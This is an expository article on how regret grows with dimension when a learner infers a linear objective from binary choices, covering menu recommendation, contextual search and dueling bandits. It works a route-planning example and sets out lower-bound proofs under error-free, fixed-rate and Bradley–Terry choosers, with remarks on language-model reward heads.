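# How regret grows with dimension when an objective is learned from binary choices

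## What is learned, from which choices, and how the loss is counted

Preference learning means inferring what someone values from their choices. A map service does this when it learns from the routes a driver takes, and a company does it when it trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of its answers. Theorists study the problem as a game over many rounds between a *learner*, which is an algorithm, and a *chooser*, who has a fixed objective that the learner cannot see. In each round, the learner makes a recommendation, observes a choice and revises its estimate of the objective. Its early recommendations are poor, and the value the chooser would lose by following them is the learner's *regret*. How much regret the learner must accumulate depends on how many attributes the objective includes and how reliably the chooser answers.

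Several groups arrived at the central version of the game separately, so it has several names. Optimization researchers call it online inverse linear optimization. Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, came to it from route planning and call it contextual recommendation. Dewasurendra (2026), in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, came to it from supervised fine-tuning, where a model is trained on one good answer to each question, without any scores.

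### A driver and two attributes

Gollapudi and colleagues start with a map service that has to return one route out of many to a driver whose trade-off of travel time against traffic, turns and distance is unknown. In a simplified example, each route has one score for speed and one for ease, where zero is average and negative numbers are worse. If the driver gives speed a weight of 0.6 and ease a weight of 0.8, a route with speed 0.8 and ease −0.2 is worth 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 to the driver.

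In general an option is a vector $x$ of $d$ scores, the chooser's $d$ weights form the *objective vector* $w^*$, and the *value* of the option is the weighted sum $\langle w^*, x\rangle = w^*_1x_1 + \dots + w^*_dx_d$. The number $d$ is the *dimension*. The options on offer in round $t$ make up the *menu* $X_t$, and a choice from a menu of two is a *binary choice*. The number of rounds $T$ is the *horizon*. If the learner recommends $\hat x_t$ in round $t$, its regret after $T$ rounds is

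$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_{x\in X_t}\langle w^*,x\rangle-\langle w^*,\hat x_t\rangle\Big).$$

Suppose the learner begins by assuming that only speed matters, so its first estimate of the weights is (1, 0). After each wrong recommendation it adds to the estimate the difference between the route the driver took and the route it recommended. Three rounds might go like this:

| Round | Routes on offer (speed, ease) | Value to the driver | Learner's estimate | Learner recommends | Driver takes | Value lost |
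|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (0.8, −0.2), B (0.2, 0.6) | A 0.32, B 0.60 | (1, 0) | A | B | 0.28 |
| 2 | C (0.9, 0.1), D (0.3, 0.5) | C 0.62, D 0.58 | (0.4, 0.8) | D | C | 0.04 |
| 3 | E (0.5, 0.5), F (0.7, −0.1) | E 0.70, F 0.34 | (1.0, 0.4) | E | E | 0 |

The regret after three rounds is 0.28 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.32. The learner cannot compute this number because it sees the routes and the driver's choices, but never the values or the size of its mistakes. This differs from the usual bandit problem, in which a learner observes the reward, perhaps with noise, for whatever it picked.

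Regret weights each mistake by the loss it causes. Rounds 1 and 2 are both mistakes, but the loss in round 2 is a seventh as large because the driver barely prefers C to D. A learner can therefore keep making mistakes forever and still have finite regret, if the losses shrink fast enough. In *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, Sakaue (2026) states explicitly that his result bounds the total loss and does not claim that the number of suboptimal recommendations is finite.

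The proofs in this field put a limit, or bound, on $R_T$ that holds for every $w^*$ and every sequence of menus, including menus that an adversary picks after watching the learner. These bounds are stated up to a constant factor, so $O(\sqrt d)$ means at most some fixed number times √d, and $\Omega(\sqrt d)$ means at least some fixed number times √d. How regret grows with $T$ matters as much as how it grows with $d$. If regret grows like √T, the average loss per round goes to zero, but the total still rises from 10 to 1,000 (times a constant) between round 100 and round 1,000,000. Growth like ln T is much slower, from 4.6 to 13.8 over the same rounds, but it never stops either. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, illustrate the difference with a medical resident who learns by watching an attending physician choose treatments. Under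 a bound that grows with $T$, the resident may keep doing harm throughout their career. A *horizon-free* bound does not grow with $T$, so it limits the total harm the resident will ever do.

The learner in the table is *proper* in Cai and colleagues' sense: it fixes a nonzero estimate of $w^*$ before it sees the menu, then recommends the best option under that estimate. An *improper* learner may use any rule that turns the menu and the history into a recommendation. Dewasurendra's algorithm takes a weighted vote among a very large number of tests, and there may be no weight vector under which the winner of the vote is the best option. The distinction matters mainly to someone who wants to know what the driver seems to care about, rather than just get good routes, because only the proper learner provides an estimate of $w^*$.

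### Menus, guesses and duels

Choices can reach a learner in other ways, and results about one protocol do not automatically carry over to another.

| Protocol | What the learner knows beforehand | What it does | What it observes | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu recommendation | The menu | Recommends one option | The option the chooser takes | The recommended option's shortfall from the best one |
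| Contextual search | One option, or more generally one direction | Guesses its value | "Too high" or "too low" | The error of the guess |
| Duel | The set of available options | Picks two of them | Which of the two the chooser prefers | The shortfall of both picks from the best option |

*Contextual search* comes from problems in pricing and medicine. Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu (2016), in *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making*, describe a firm that sets a price for a product with known features and learns only whether the product sold, and a doctor who sets a dose and learns only whether it was above or below the ideal one. The learner sees a feature vector, chooses a number, and finds out which side of the true value it fell on.

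Learning from a binary choice is much like contextual search. Recommending A over B is a guess about the sign of their difference in value, and the driver's choice reveals that sign. But a contextual searcher can move the threshold. It can ask whether a route is worth more than 0.5, then whether it is worth more than 0.25, and so halve its uncertainty each time. With a menu of two, the threshold is always zero, and the learner has to wait for a different pair of options. On larger menus, Sakaue points out, the learner is further limited because it generally doesn't know until after its recommendation which option the feedback will compare with the recommended one.

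Papers on contextual search also measure loss differently. Lobel and colleagues count the guesses that miss by more than a tolerance ε. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) sums the absolute errors instead. In one dimension, a learner that bisects the interval from 0 to 1 makes errors of at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the errors sum to at most 1 however many guesses it makes. But the number of guesses that miss by more than ε can grow like $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, which has no limit as ε shrinks. Pricing needs yet another measure, because a price slightly above the buyer's value loses the whole sale, while a price slightly below it loses only the difference.

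The idea of a *duel* comes from search engines. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) describes an engine that blends the results of two ranking functions and uses clicks to tell which one the user prefers. The engine chooses which two functions to compare, and the user gets results from both, even if one is worse. Language-model developers do something similar when they show a user two candidate answers.

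Suppose routes E, B and F from the table are all available, with values 0.70, 0.60 and 0.34, and the learner compares B with F. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) distinguishes two measures of regret. *Average* regret is the best value minus the mean of the two picks, here 0.70 − 0.47 = 0.23. *Weak* regret is the best value minus the better pick, here 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. The paper uses average regret because weak regret never exceeds it. Yue and Joachims use a third measure. For each pick, they take the probability that people would prefer the best option to it and subtract one half, then add the two results. If preference probabilities follow the logistic curve, this gives 0.025 + 0.089 = 0.114. For small gaps in value, this measure is about half the average regret, so the choice between them matters little. For large gaps, the probabilities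 level off while the values do not, so a bound on one measure gives little information about the other.

A duel also requires the learner to decide which routes to compare. When the driver picks from the whole menu, the learner sees the same choice whichever route it recommended, so it loses no information by always recommending its current best guess. In a duel, the learner sees only the driver's choice between the two routes it selected. It could select its best guess twice to avoid the risk of a worse second route, but it would learn nothing. To learn, it has to show the driver two different routes, and if one route is better than all the others, it incurs regret on at least one of the two.

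### Three ways of answering

The driver in the table is *error-free*, meaning that the driver always takes a route with the highest value under $w^*$. If two routes tie, the driver may take either. Real choosers make mistakes, and most of the theory uses one of two simple models of those mistakes.

In the first model, the chooser reports the wrong option with a fixed probability $p$ below one half, whatever the options are. The *answer reliability* $\rho = 1 - 2p$ is the probability of a right answer minus the probability of a wrong one. It is 1 for a chooser who never errs and 0 for one who answers at random. In his work on contextual search, Sakaue writes κ for this quantity, but the literature on duels uses that letter for something else. He allows the probability of a wrong answer to vary from round to round, as long as it never exceeds $p$.

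The *Bradley–Terry model* ties the chance of error to the size of the difference. If $a$ has value $v(a)$ and $b$ has value $v(b)$, the chooser prefers $a$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v(a)-v(b))}}.$$

Equal options give one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap widens. The contrast with a fixed rate of, say, 10 percent is stark:

| Value gap between the options | Wrong answers at a fixed rate, $p$ = 0.1 | Wrong answers under Bradley–Terry |
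|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 10% | 4.7% |

A Bradley–Terry chooser errs most often when the options are close in value. No $p$ below one half bounds its error rate, because the rate exceeds any such $p$ when the gap is small enough. A guarantee for choices flipped at a fixed rate therefore does not extend to Bradley–Terry choices unless the options differ by some minimum amount. However, a wrong recommendation between close options also adds the least regret.

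Which model fits people is an empirical question, and simulations often combine several models. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, starts with a perfectly rational simulated teacher, replaces it with a Bradley–Terry teacher, and then flips each answer with probability ε. Several earlier papers had tested their methods only on the perfect teacher, a practice that *B-Pref* criticises as unrealistic.

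Regret is usually measured against the best option under $w^*$, even when the chooser errs and picks something else. Some results measure it against the chooser's actual picks instead. The two totals differ by exactly the value the chooser lost through errors, so a learner that imitates a careless chooser can look good by the second measure.

### The unit-ball scale

Regret has the units of value. If every weight in $w^*$ is multiplied by ten, an error-free driver takes the same routes and the learning problem is no harder, but the regret is ten times as large. Bounds can therefore be compared only on a common scale. Most of the work on menus uses the *unit ball*, which means that $w^*$ and every option have Euclidean length at most 1. The Euclidean length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The driver's weights have length exactly 1, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and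 all six routes are shorter than 1.

Another natural convention lets each weight range independently between −1 and 1, so that $w^*$ lies in a cube. Each corner of the cube has length $\sqrt d$, which is 10 when $d = 100$. Dewasurendra proves that no learner can keep its expected loss below $d/2$ for a family of objectives at such corners. Cai and colleagues observe that shrinking those objectives to length 1 divides the regret by $\sqrt d$, leaving $\sqrt d/2$. For $d = 100$, the bound is therefore 50 on the cube and 5 on the ball. Their own lower bound is $\sqrt d$ times the length of the longest possible $w^*$. This gives $d$ for the cube and $\sqrt d$ for the ball.

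Dewasurendra also proves an upper bound of order $d$ for linear objectives on the unit ball, but his lower bound of order $d$ does not apply there. The lower bound on the ball is only $\sqrt{d}$, and the gap between it and the upper bound stayed open until autumn 2026. Restricting attention to binary choices does not avoid the lower bound, since Sakaue's version of it uses only menus of two.

The ball has the advantage of keeping the stakes constant. Two options of length at most 1 differ by a vector of length at most 2, so the largest possible value gap is 2 in any dimension, and any growth in regret with $d$ reflects the difficulty of learning. On the cube, the objective gets bigger with every added attribute. That may suit some applications, but a driver who also starts to notice scenery and tolls does not usually care more about the trip as a whole.

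The scale affects how a Bradley–Terry chooser behaves as well as how the loss is counted. On the unit ball the gap is at most 2, so even in the clearest comparison the chooser picks the worse option 11.9 percent of the time, and the gap of 3 in the table's last row cannot occur. If the driver in the example were a Bradley–Terry chooser, D would be chosen over C in round 2 about 49 times in 100. A more decisive chooser needs a longer $w^*$, so papers on duels allow a wider range of values. Their bounds must then account for the saturation constant, which grows exponentially with that range.

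### What d is in a reward model

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Usually, a network turns each pair of prompt and answer into a list of numbers, the activations of its last hidden layer, and a linear head takes their weighted sum. The options are the candidate answers to one prompt. In Dewasurendra's notation, which fits this case, the reward is $\langle w, \phi(x,a)\rangle$, where $x$ is the prompt, $a$ is the answer, $\phi$ maps the pair to features, and $w$ is the vector of weights.

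If only the head is trained, $w^*$ has one entry per feature, so $d$ is the width of the feature layer and does not depend on the vocabulary size or the number of prompts. For a layer 4,096 units wide, √d is 64, so a bound of order √d is 64 times smaller than one of order $d$, ignoring constants.

This relies on two assumptions: people's preferences are (close to) linear in the features the network computes, and those features stay fixed. If training also changes the layers beneath the head, $w^*$ no longer applies to a fixed list of attributes. For one class of neural reward functions, Dewasurendra gives a bound that grows with the number of trainable weights instead, which in a language model can mean billions instead of thousands. He does not present the algorithm behind this bound as practical. Training a language model on comparisons also usually adds a penalty for departing from the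 reference policy, the model it started from, which changes the quantity the learner is trying to maximise.

### Why the weights can stay unknown

A learner with low regret may never find $w^*$. Cai and colleagues note that it could not do so in any case, since no data can separate two objectives that lead to the same choices. An error-free driver with weights (1.2, 1.6) takes the same routes as one with weights (0.6, 0.8). If all the routes on every menu carry the same toll, no choice reveals how much the driver minds tolls, and no recommendation suffers from the learner's ignorance of it. Dewasurendra makes a similar point about rewards: a bonus that goes equally to every answer to a given prompt changes no decision, so demonstrations cannot identify it. (Bradley–Terry choosers give away a little more. The frequency of their errors depends on the length of $w^*$, so the learner can estimate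 that length too.)

Even a visibly wrong estimate can give good advice. In round 3 the learner held the estimate (1.0, 0.4), which points 31 degrees away from the driver's true weights and has their order reversed, since it puts speed above ease. It still recommended the right route. An estimate $\hat w$ fails only on menus where it and $w^*$ disagree about the ranking, and the cost of the failure has a limit. Let δ be the best option minus the recommended one. Then $\langle w^*,\delta\rangle$ is the value lost, and $\langle \hat w,\delta\rangle$ is zero or negative, because the learner preferred its own pick. Subtracting a positive multiple of $\hat w$ from $w^*$ can therefore only increase the product with δ:

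$$\langle w^*,\delta\rangle \;\le\; \langle w^*-c\,\hat w,\ \delta\rangle \;\le\; \|w^*-c\,\hat w\|\,\|\delta\| \qquad\text{for every } c\ge 0.$$

If the angle θ between $\hat w$ and $w^*$ is less than 90 degrees, the best choice of $c$ makes the first factor on the right equal to the length of $w^*$ times sin θ. On the unit ball, the loss in a round is then at most 2 sin θ. This bound allows a loss of about 1 on the worst menu when θ is 31 degrees, but at most 0.035 when θ is at most one degree. The learner needs this accuracy only in directions where the options on a menu differ.

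The guarantee applies to a learner that keeps seeing choices. If tolls begin to vary in round 10,000, the learner may incur regret because it doesn't know how the driver views them, and a horizon-free bound already includes that regret. Someone who stops the learning at round 9,999 and uses the estimate to score new routes has no such guarantee. Low regret up to that point shows that the estimate was good enough for the menus that came up, but those menus contained no information about the driver's view of tolls.

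## Proofs that some loss is unavoidable

A learner that has never seen tolls vary has to guess, the first time they do, whether the driver minds them. The lower bounds on regret all come from repeating that situation. The weights determine the answers to $d$ separate yes-or-no questions, and the learner faces each question before it has any evidence about the answer. The total regret depends on how many times the chooser must answer a question before the learner can rely on the answer.

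### One question per attribute

Suppose each of the $d$ weights is either $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$, with its sign decided by its own fair coin toss, so that $w^*$ has length 1. In round $i$, for $i$ from 1 to $d$, the menu consists of $e_i$ and $-e_i$, where $e_i$ scores 1 on attribute $i$ and 0 on everything else. One option is therefore worth $1/\sqrt d$ to the chooser and the other $-1/\sqrt d$.

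Earlier choices reveal the signs of earlier weights and nothing about weight $i$. Whatever rule the learner follows, it picks the worse option with probability one half, and a wrong pick costs $2/\sqrt d$. The expected regret after $d$ rounds is therefore

$$d\cdot\frac12\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt d}=\sqrt d .$$

With four attributes, each weight is 0.5 or −0.5. If the signs are (+, −, −, +) and the learner always picks $e_i$, it loses 1 in each of rounds 2 and 3, for a total of 2. This is also the average total over all 16 sign patterns.

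| Attributes ($d$) | Size of each weight | Cost of a wrong pick | Expected wrong picks | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 50 | 10 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 2,048 | 64 |

The number of wrong picks follows the same binomial distribution for every learner, so luck matters little when $d$ is large. With 100 attributes, the standard deviation of the regret is 1, and a learner has about one chance in a thousand of a regret below 7.

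Cai and colleagues credit this construction to a 2025 paper by Sakaue, Tsuchiya, Bao and Oki, and Sakaue has since written out the proof for menus. His theorem concerns a fixed $w^*$, while the argument so far picks $w^*$ by coin tosses. The fixed case follows because if the expected regret averages $\sqrt d$ over all sign patterns, it must be at least $\sqrt d$ for at least one of them. That pattern, which depends on the learner, can serve as the fixed objective. If the learner never randomises, an adversary can predict all its picks, set every weight against them and make it lose $2\sqrt d$.

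In general, the expected regret is the sum of the sizes of the weights. Among weight vectors of length 1, that sum is largest when all the weights have the same size. If the learner didn't know the signs of the driver's weights of 0.6 and 0.8, its expected regret would be 1.4, just below the 1.41 for two equal weights.

After round $d$, the adversary in Sakaue's proof keeps repeating the first menu, and a learner that remembers the earlier choice loses nothing more. The proof's lower bound therefore stays at $\sqrt d$ however long the game runs. No adversary can force a much larger loss on the best learner, because *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that never loses more than $13\sqrt d$. With 100 attributes, the best learner's worst-case loss is therefore between 10 and 130.

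### Advance knowledge that does not help

The proof works even if the learner has the full schedule of menus, the size of every weight and unlimited computing time, as long as it doesn't know the signs of the weights. In particular, the learner knows before each pick which two options the chooser's answer will compare. The floor therefore doesn't depend on the uncertainty about the direction of comparison that comes with larger menus.

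Choosing a threshold, which the learner can do in contextual search but not with menus, doesn't lower the minimum loss either. Suppose the learner has to guess the value of $e_i$, which is either $a$ or $-a$ with $a=1/\sqrt d$. Any guess $\hat y$ satisfies $|\hat y-a|+|\hat y+a|\ge 2a$, so its average error over the two values is at least $a$. For $d$ such guesses, the average errors add up to at least $\sqrt d$. A well-placed threshold reveals the correct value for later rounds, but only after the learner has incurred the loss from the first guess.

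Cai and colleagues prove the bound for a third protocol, the *cutting-plane game*. The learner names a point $p_t$, and an adversary replies with a unit vector $v_t$ pointing to the side of $p_t$ where $w^*$ lies. The learner loses $\langle w^*-p_t,v_t\rangle$, the distance from $p_t$ to $w^*$ measured along $v_t$. In round $j$ the adversary gives the $j$-th coordinate of $w^*$, which has size $1/\sqrt d$, the opposite sign to the $j$-th coordinate of $p_j$. The loss in that round is $1/\sqrt d$ plus the size of $p_j$'s coordinate, so the learner loses at least $\sqrt d$ over $d$ rounds in every run, and the proof needs no averaging. The game is useful for designing algorithms because a good strategy for it can be converted into a good recommender. But this conversion doesn't turn lower bounds for the game into lower bounds for menus, so menus need a separate proof.

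The same paper points out that its lower bound holds even if the adversary reveals the exact loss after every round, and that the best achievable worst-case regret under these rules is exactly $\sqrt d$. The learner that achieves it always chooses the shortest vector consistent with the losses revealed so far. Each revealed loss determines the component of $w^*$ along $v_t$. The unknown part of $w^*$ starts with squared length at most 1, and a round with loss $r$ reduces this squared length by at least $r^2$, so the squares of all the losses sum to at most 1. At most $d$ rounds can have a positive loss, because each of them adds a new independent direction in which $w^*$ is known. The total loss is therefore at most $\sqrt d$, the largest possible sum of $d$ numbers whose squares sum to 1. Some loss is unavoidable because the learner must choose before it receives feedback, and more detailed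 feedback afterwards would not change that.

### Fewer rounds than attributes

If the game ends before round $d$, the adversary should not waste weight on attributes that never come up. With 100 attributes and 25 rounds, weights of size 0.1 give an expected regret of only 2.5. Putting all the weight on 25 attributes, at 0.2 each, raises it to 5. In general, for $T$ below $d$, weights of size $1/\sqrt T$ on $T$ attributes give

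$$T\cdot\frac12\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt T}=\sqrt T .$$

Together with the earlier argument, this gives a lower bound on regret of $\min(\sqrt T,\sqrt d)$. The bound has the right order for all $T$ and $d$, because the oldest method in Sakaue's comparison of algorithms, a gradient-descent rule by Bärmann and colleagues, has regret of order $\sqrt T$ in any dimension.

The floor does not depend on $d$ for the first $d$ rounds. A reward head with 4,096 features and one with 100 features both have a floor of 10 after 100 rounds. After that, the smaller head's floor stays at 10, while the larger head's rises to 64 by round 4,096. An experiment with fewer rounds than attributes can't show the $\sqrt d$ growth in the worst case, however large $d$ is.

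### Answers that are wrong at a fixed rate

An error-free chooser settles each question with one answer. Now suppose each answer is wrong with probability $p$, and call $\rho=1-2p$ the chooser's reliability. If the same question comes up $n$ times, right answers outnumber wrong ones by $\rho n$ on average, but chance moves that surplus up or down by about $\sqrt n$. The surplus exceeds this variation only after about $1/\rho^2$ answers, which is 25 if the chooser errs 40 percent of the time, 100 at 45 percent and 2,500 at 49 percent. Until then the learner is close to guessing, so each question adds about $1/\rho^2$ times as much regret as it would with an error-free chooser, and the total regret becomes of order $\sqrt d/\rho^2$.

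Sakaue proves this floor for contextual search. He fixes the contexts before play, asks about each attribute several times in a row, and flips each answer independently. To show that the learner can't beat the rough calculation with some clever scheme, he measures what one answer reveals by its *relative entropy*, the average log-likelihood ratio between the two possible signs. An answer is $+$ with probability $(1+\rho)/2$ under one sign and $(1-\rho)/2$ under the other, which gives

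$$\rho\,\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\;\le\;4\rho^2\qquad\text{for }\rho\le\tfrac14 .$$

For an error-free answer the left side is infinite, since one answer rules out one of the signs. At a 45 percent error rate it is 0.02. Relative entropy adds up over answers, so $n$ of them give at most $4\rho^2n$. Sakaue sets $n$ to $1/(16\rho^2)$, rounded down, to keep the total at most 1/4. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then differs by at most 0.36 between the two signs. The learner's guess therefore can't depend much on which sign is true, so it misses by at least $a/2$ on average in each of those rounds. With $a=1/\sqrt d$, summing over $n$ rounds for each of $d$ attributes gives a lower bound of $\sqrt d/(64\rho^2)$.

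The constant 1/64 is small enough to limit what Sakaue's proof shows. When $\rho$ is above 1/4, meaning an error rate below 37.5 percent, the proof uses each question only once and gives the same lower bound as without errors, $\sqrt d$. So it doesn't show that a chooser who errs 10 percent of the time is harder to learn from than one who never errs. With 100 attributes and a 45 percent error rate, the proof uses each question six times and the lower bound is 30, three times the error-free one. The factor $1/\rho^2$ describes how regret grows as the answers approach coin tosses, and an algorithm in the same paper matches it up to a constant.

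The theorem is about contextual search, but the same steps work for menus of two. If a chooser who errs at the fixed rate is offered $e_i$ and $-e_i$ on $n$ rounds in a row, the learner picks the worse option at least 32 percent of the time, averaged over the two signs. Each wrong pick adds $2a$ to the loss, so the loss per round is again more than $a/2$.

Repeating the questions forever would not raise the lower bound any further. A learner that follows the majority of $n$ past answers errs with probability at most $e^{-n\rho^2/2}$, and these bounds sum to roughly $2/\rho^2$ over all $n$. A fixed rate of wrong answers therefore increases the loss on each question, but that loss stays bounded.

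### Answers that get worse as options get closer

With a Bradley–Terry chooser, the adversary can also make the answers less reliable by making the options closer in value. At a gap of Δ, the probability of a right answer minus that of a wrong one is $\tanh(\Delta/2)$, which is about $\Delta/2$ when Δ is small. The learner then needs about $4/\Delta^2$ answers to settle a question, and it risks losing Δ on each. Halving the gap halves the loss from a mistake but quadruples the number of answers needed, so the total loss on the question doubles. The adversary gains by shrinking the gap until the learner needs all the available rounds to settle the questions.

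The measure from the last section makes this exact. For the gaps Δ and −Δ, the relative entropy of one answer is $\Delta\tanh(\Delta/2)$, which is at most $\Delta^2/2$. If $d$ questions share $T$ rounds equally, each gets $T/d$ answers, and setting

$$\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{d}{2T}}$$

keeps the total per question at 1/4 or less. As before, the learner picks the worse option more than a quarter of the time, right up to the last round. Its expected regret is at least

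$$T\cdot\frac{\Delta}{4}=\frac{\sqrt{dT}}{4\sqrt2}\approx 0.18\sqrt{dT}.$$

With 100 attributes and 10,000 rounds, each question comes up 100 times at a gap of 0.07. At that gap, the chooser answers wrongly 48 percent of the time, and the learner would need about 800 answers to tell which is right. The lower bound on regret is 177. After a million rounds it is 1,768, while the bound for an error-free chooser is still 10.

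*Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) states a lower bound of order $\sqrt{dT}$ for duels, where each round draws a new set of $K$ options from a fixed distribution and regret is averaged over the two options chosen. The calculation above covers duels too. If the learner compares $e_i$ with $-e_i$, its regret is certain to be Δ/2. If it picks the same option twice, its regret is either 0 or Δ and it learns nothing. Averaged over the two signs, the regret is Δ/2 in both cases, so no pairing avoids the loss. The adversary doesn't need to respond to the learner either, since drawing the attribute at random each round gives every question $T/d$ answers on average.

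On the unit-ball scale, this argument works only if $T$ is at least $d^2/8$. The gap between $e_i$ and $-e_i$ is twice the weight, so all $d$ weights have size Δ/2 and $w^*$ has length $d/\sqrt{8T}$, which must be at most 1. For a reward head with 4,096 features, the game must last at least about 2.1 million rounds. In a shorter game, the adversary can use only about $\sqrt{8T}$ of the attributes, and the lower bound becomes about $0.3\,T^{3/4}$, regardless of $d$. A more decisive chooser, with a $w^*$ of length up to $B$, shortens the required game to $d^2/(8B^2)$ rounds but does not reduce the lower bound, because the adversary can still make the gaps as small as it likes.

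### Why larger menus can cost more

A menu of two options makes the learner answer only one question per round, but a larger menu can make it answer many at once. For example, a menu can contain every option that scores either $1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$ on each of $m$ chosen attributes and 0 elsewhere. This gives $2^m$ options, all of length 1. If each of the $m$ weights has size $a$, each wrong sign lowers an option's value by $2a/\sqrt m$, so an option with all $m$ signs wrong is $2a\sqrt m$ worse than the best one. With a menu of two, the learner can lose at most $2a$.

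The information in an answer doesn't grow to match. When two possible gaps differ by $h$, the relative entropy of a Bradley–Terry answer is at most $h^2/8$. Reversing one weight changes the gap between two of these options by at most $4a/\sqrt m$, so one duel yields at most $2a^2/m$ about each of the $m$ weights and $2a^2$ about all of them together. A duel between $e_i$ and $-e_i$ has the same limit of $2a^2$, all of it about one weight. The learner thus gets no more information per round while the stakes are $\sqrt m$ times higher. Dividing the $d$ attributes into groups of $m$ and repeating the calculation gives a floor of

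$$\frac{\sqrt{m\,d\,T}}{4\sqrt2}=\frac{\sqrt{d\,T\log_2K}}{4\sqrt2}\qquad\text{with }K=2^m\text{ options},$$

again for $T$ of at least $d^2/8$. Two options give $\sqrt{dT}$, and $2^d$ options give $d\sqrt T$, up to the constant. With 100 attributes and 10,000 rounds, the floor is 177 for two options, 559 for 1,024 options and 1,768 for $2^{100}$.

The dependence on $K$ also clarifies a comparison in Saha and Gopalan's paper. They give one algorithm with regret of order $d\sqrt T$ and another of order $\sqrt{dT\log K}$, leaving out further logarithms, and describe the first as a factor of $\sqrt d$ above the best possible. This is correct when $K$ is small. If the number of options grows exponentially with $d$, the two bounds have the same order and neither can be improved by a factor of $\sqrt d$. However, the lower bound increases with the number of options only if they also combine the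 attributes in many different ways. If a thousand routes differ only in their tolls, the learner still only has to learn how much tolls matter.

For an error-free chooser, larger menus have the opposite effect in this construction. If the menu holds all $2^d$ combinations and every weight has size $1/\sqrt d$, the first choice reveals every sign. The learner loses 1 on average in that round and nothing afterwards, compared with $\sqrt d$ when the questions come up one by one.

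### The floors compared, and how typical they are

Constants aside, the arguments give the following floors on the unit ball.

| Chooser | Menus of two | Up to $2^d$ options | Number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | Below $d$ |
| Error-free | $\sqrt d$ | $\sqrt d$ | At least $d$ |
| Wrong at a fixed rate | $\sqrt d/\rho^2$ | At least $\sqrt d/\rho^2$ | At least about $d/(16\rho^2)$ |
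| Bradley–Terry, in duels | $\sqrt{dT}$ | $d\sqrt T$ | At least $d^2/8$ |

Each entry means that every learner loses at least that much on some objective. That objective can differ between learners, because a learner that happens to start with the right weights loses nothing. But no learner can start with the right weights for all $2^d$ sign patterns, and when the pattern is drawn at random, every learner loses the stated amount on average.

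The loss also occurs when menus are random instead of chosen by an adversary. Suppose each round presents a random attribute and the chooser makes no errors. With 100 attributes, an average of 63 have appeared after 100 rounds and 99 after 500, so the expected regret is 6.3 and then 9.9, close to the full 10.

Prior knowledge reduces regret only by a constant factor unless it improves as $d$ grows. A map service, for example, can assume that most drivers prefer short trips to long ones. If it can guess each sign correctly 90 percent of the time before seeing any choices, the expected regret from 100 equally important questions falls from 10 to 2, but it still grows like $\sqrt d$. Unequal weights can reduce regret more. If each attribute matters half as much as the one before and the learner knows this order, the sizes of the weights add up to less than 1.74 in any dimension, and the regret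 from asking about their signs one by one stays below 1.74 too. The $\sqrt d$ floor is therefore most relevant to objectives in which many attributes matter about equally and the learner has little prior knowledge of their signs.

The growth with $T$ under Bradley–Terry choices is more fragile, because the adversary sets the gaps to about $\sqrt{d/T}$. The objective that forces a loss of $\sqrt{dT}$ over a million rounds therefore differs from the one that does so over ten thousand. A driver's weights don't depend on how long the map service runs. If the same $d$ questions keep coming up at a fixed gap $\Delta$, the learner eventually answers them all correctly, and its total loss is of order $d/\Delta$, however large $T$ is.

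Real menus fall somewhere in between, because new near-ties keep appearing. Roughly, and ignoring $d$, after $t$ informative choices a learner can estimate the gap between two options to within about $1/\sqrt t$, so it makes mistakes mainly on menus with a smaller gap than that. If gaps are spread evenly near zero, those menus make up a share of about $1/\sqrt t$, and the loss from each mistake is at most about $1/\sqrt t$. The expected loss in round $t$ is then about $1/t$, and the total grows like $\ln T$ instead of $\sqrt T$. This estimate fails if most of the options are nearly tied, as they may be when a service shows only routes it already rates highly.

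## Error-free choices: algorithms whose total loss is proportional to d

An error-free chooser answers near-ties as reliably as any other question, so a learner's total loss may stay below a fixed bound however long it runs. Finding an efficient algorithm that provably achieves this took from 2017 to September 2026. Nearly all the algorithms developed along the way play the cutting-plane game. Their proofs measure either the distance from the estimate to $w^*$, the volume of the region where $w^*$ could still lie, or the size of a matrix that records which directions have come up.

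### How a choice becomes a cut

Gollapudi and colleagues showed that any strategy for the cutting-plane game, in which the learner names a point $p_t$ and receives a unit vector $v_t$ in reply, can serve as a recommender. The learner treats $p_t$ as its estimate of the weights and recommends $\hat x_t$, the best option on the menu under that estimate. The chooser takes $x_t$. Let $\delta_t=x_t-\hat x_t$. Then

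$$\langle w^*,\delta_t\rangle\ge 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\langle p_t,\delta_t\rangle\le 0,$$

because $x_t$ is the best option for the chooser and $\hat x_t$ is the best option under the learner's estimate. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives $\langle w^*-p_t,\delta_t\rangle\ge 0$, so $v_t=\delta_t/\|\delta_t\|$ points to the side of $p_t$ where $w^*$ lies, as a legal reply must. If the learner recommended what the chooser took, it lost nothing and skips the round.

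The loss in the game is $r_t=\langle w^*-p_t,v_t\rangle$. It limits the value lost on the menu:

$$\langle w^*,\delta_t\rangle\;\le\;\langle w^*-p_t,\delta_t\rangle\;=\;\|\delta_t\|\,r_t\;\le\;2r_t .$$

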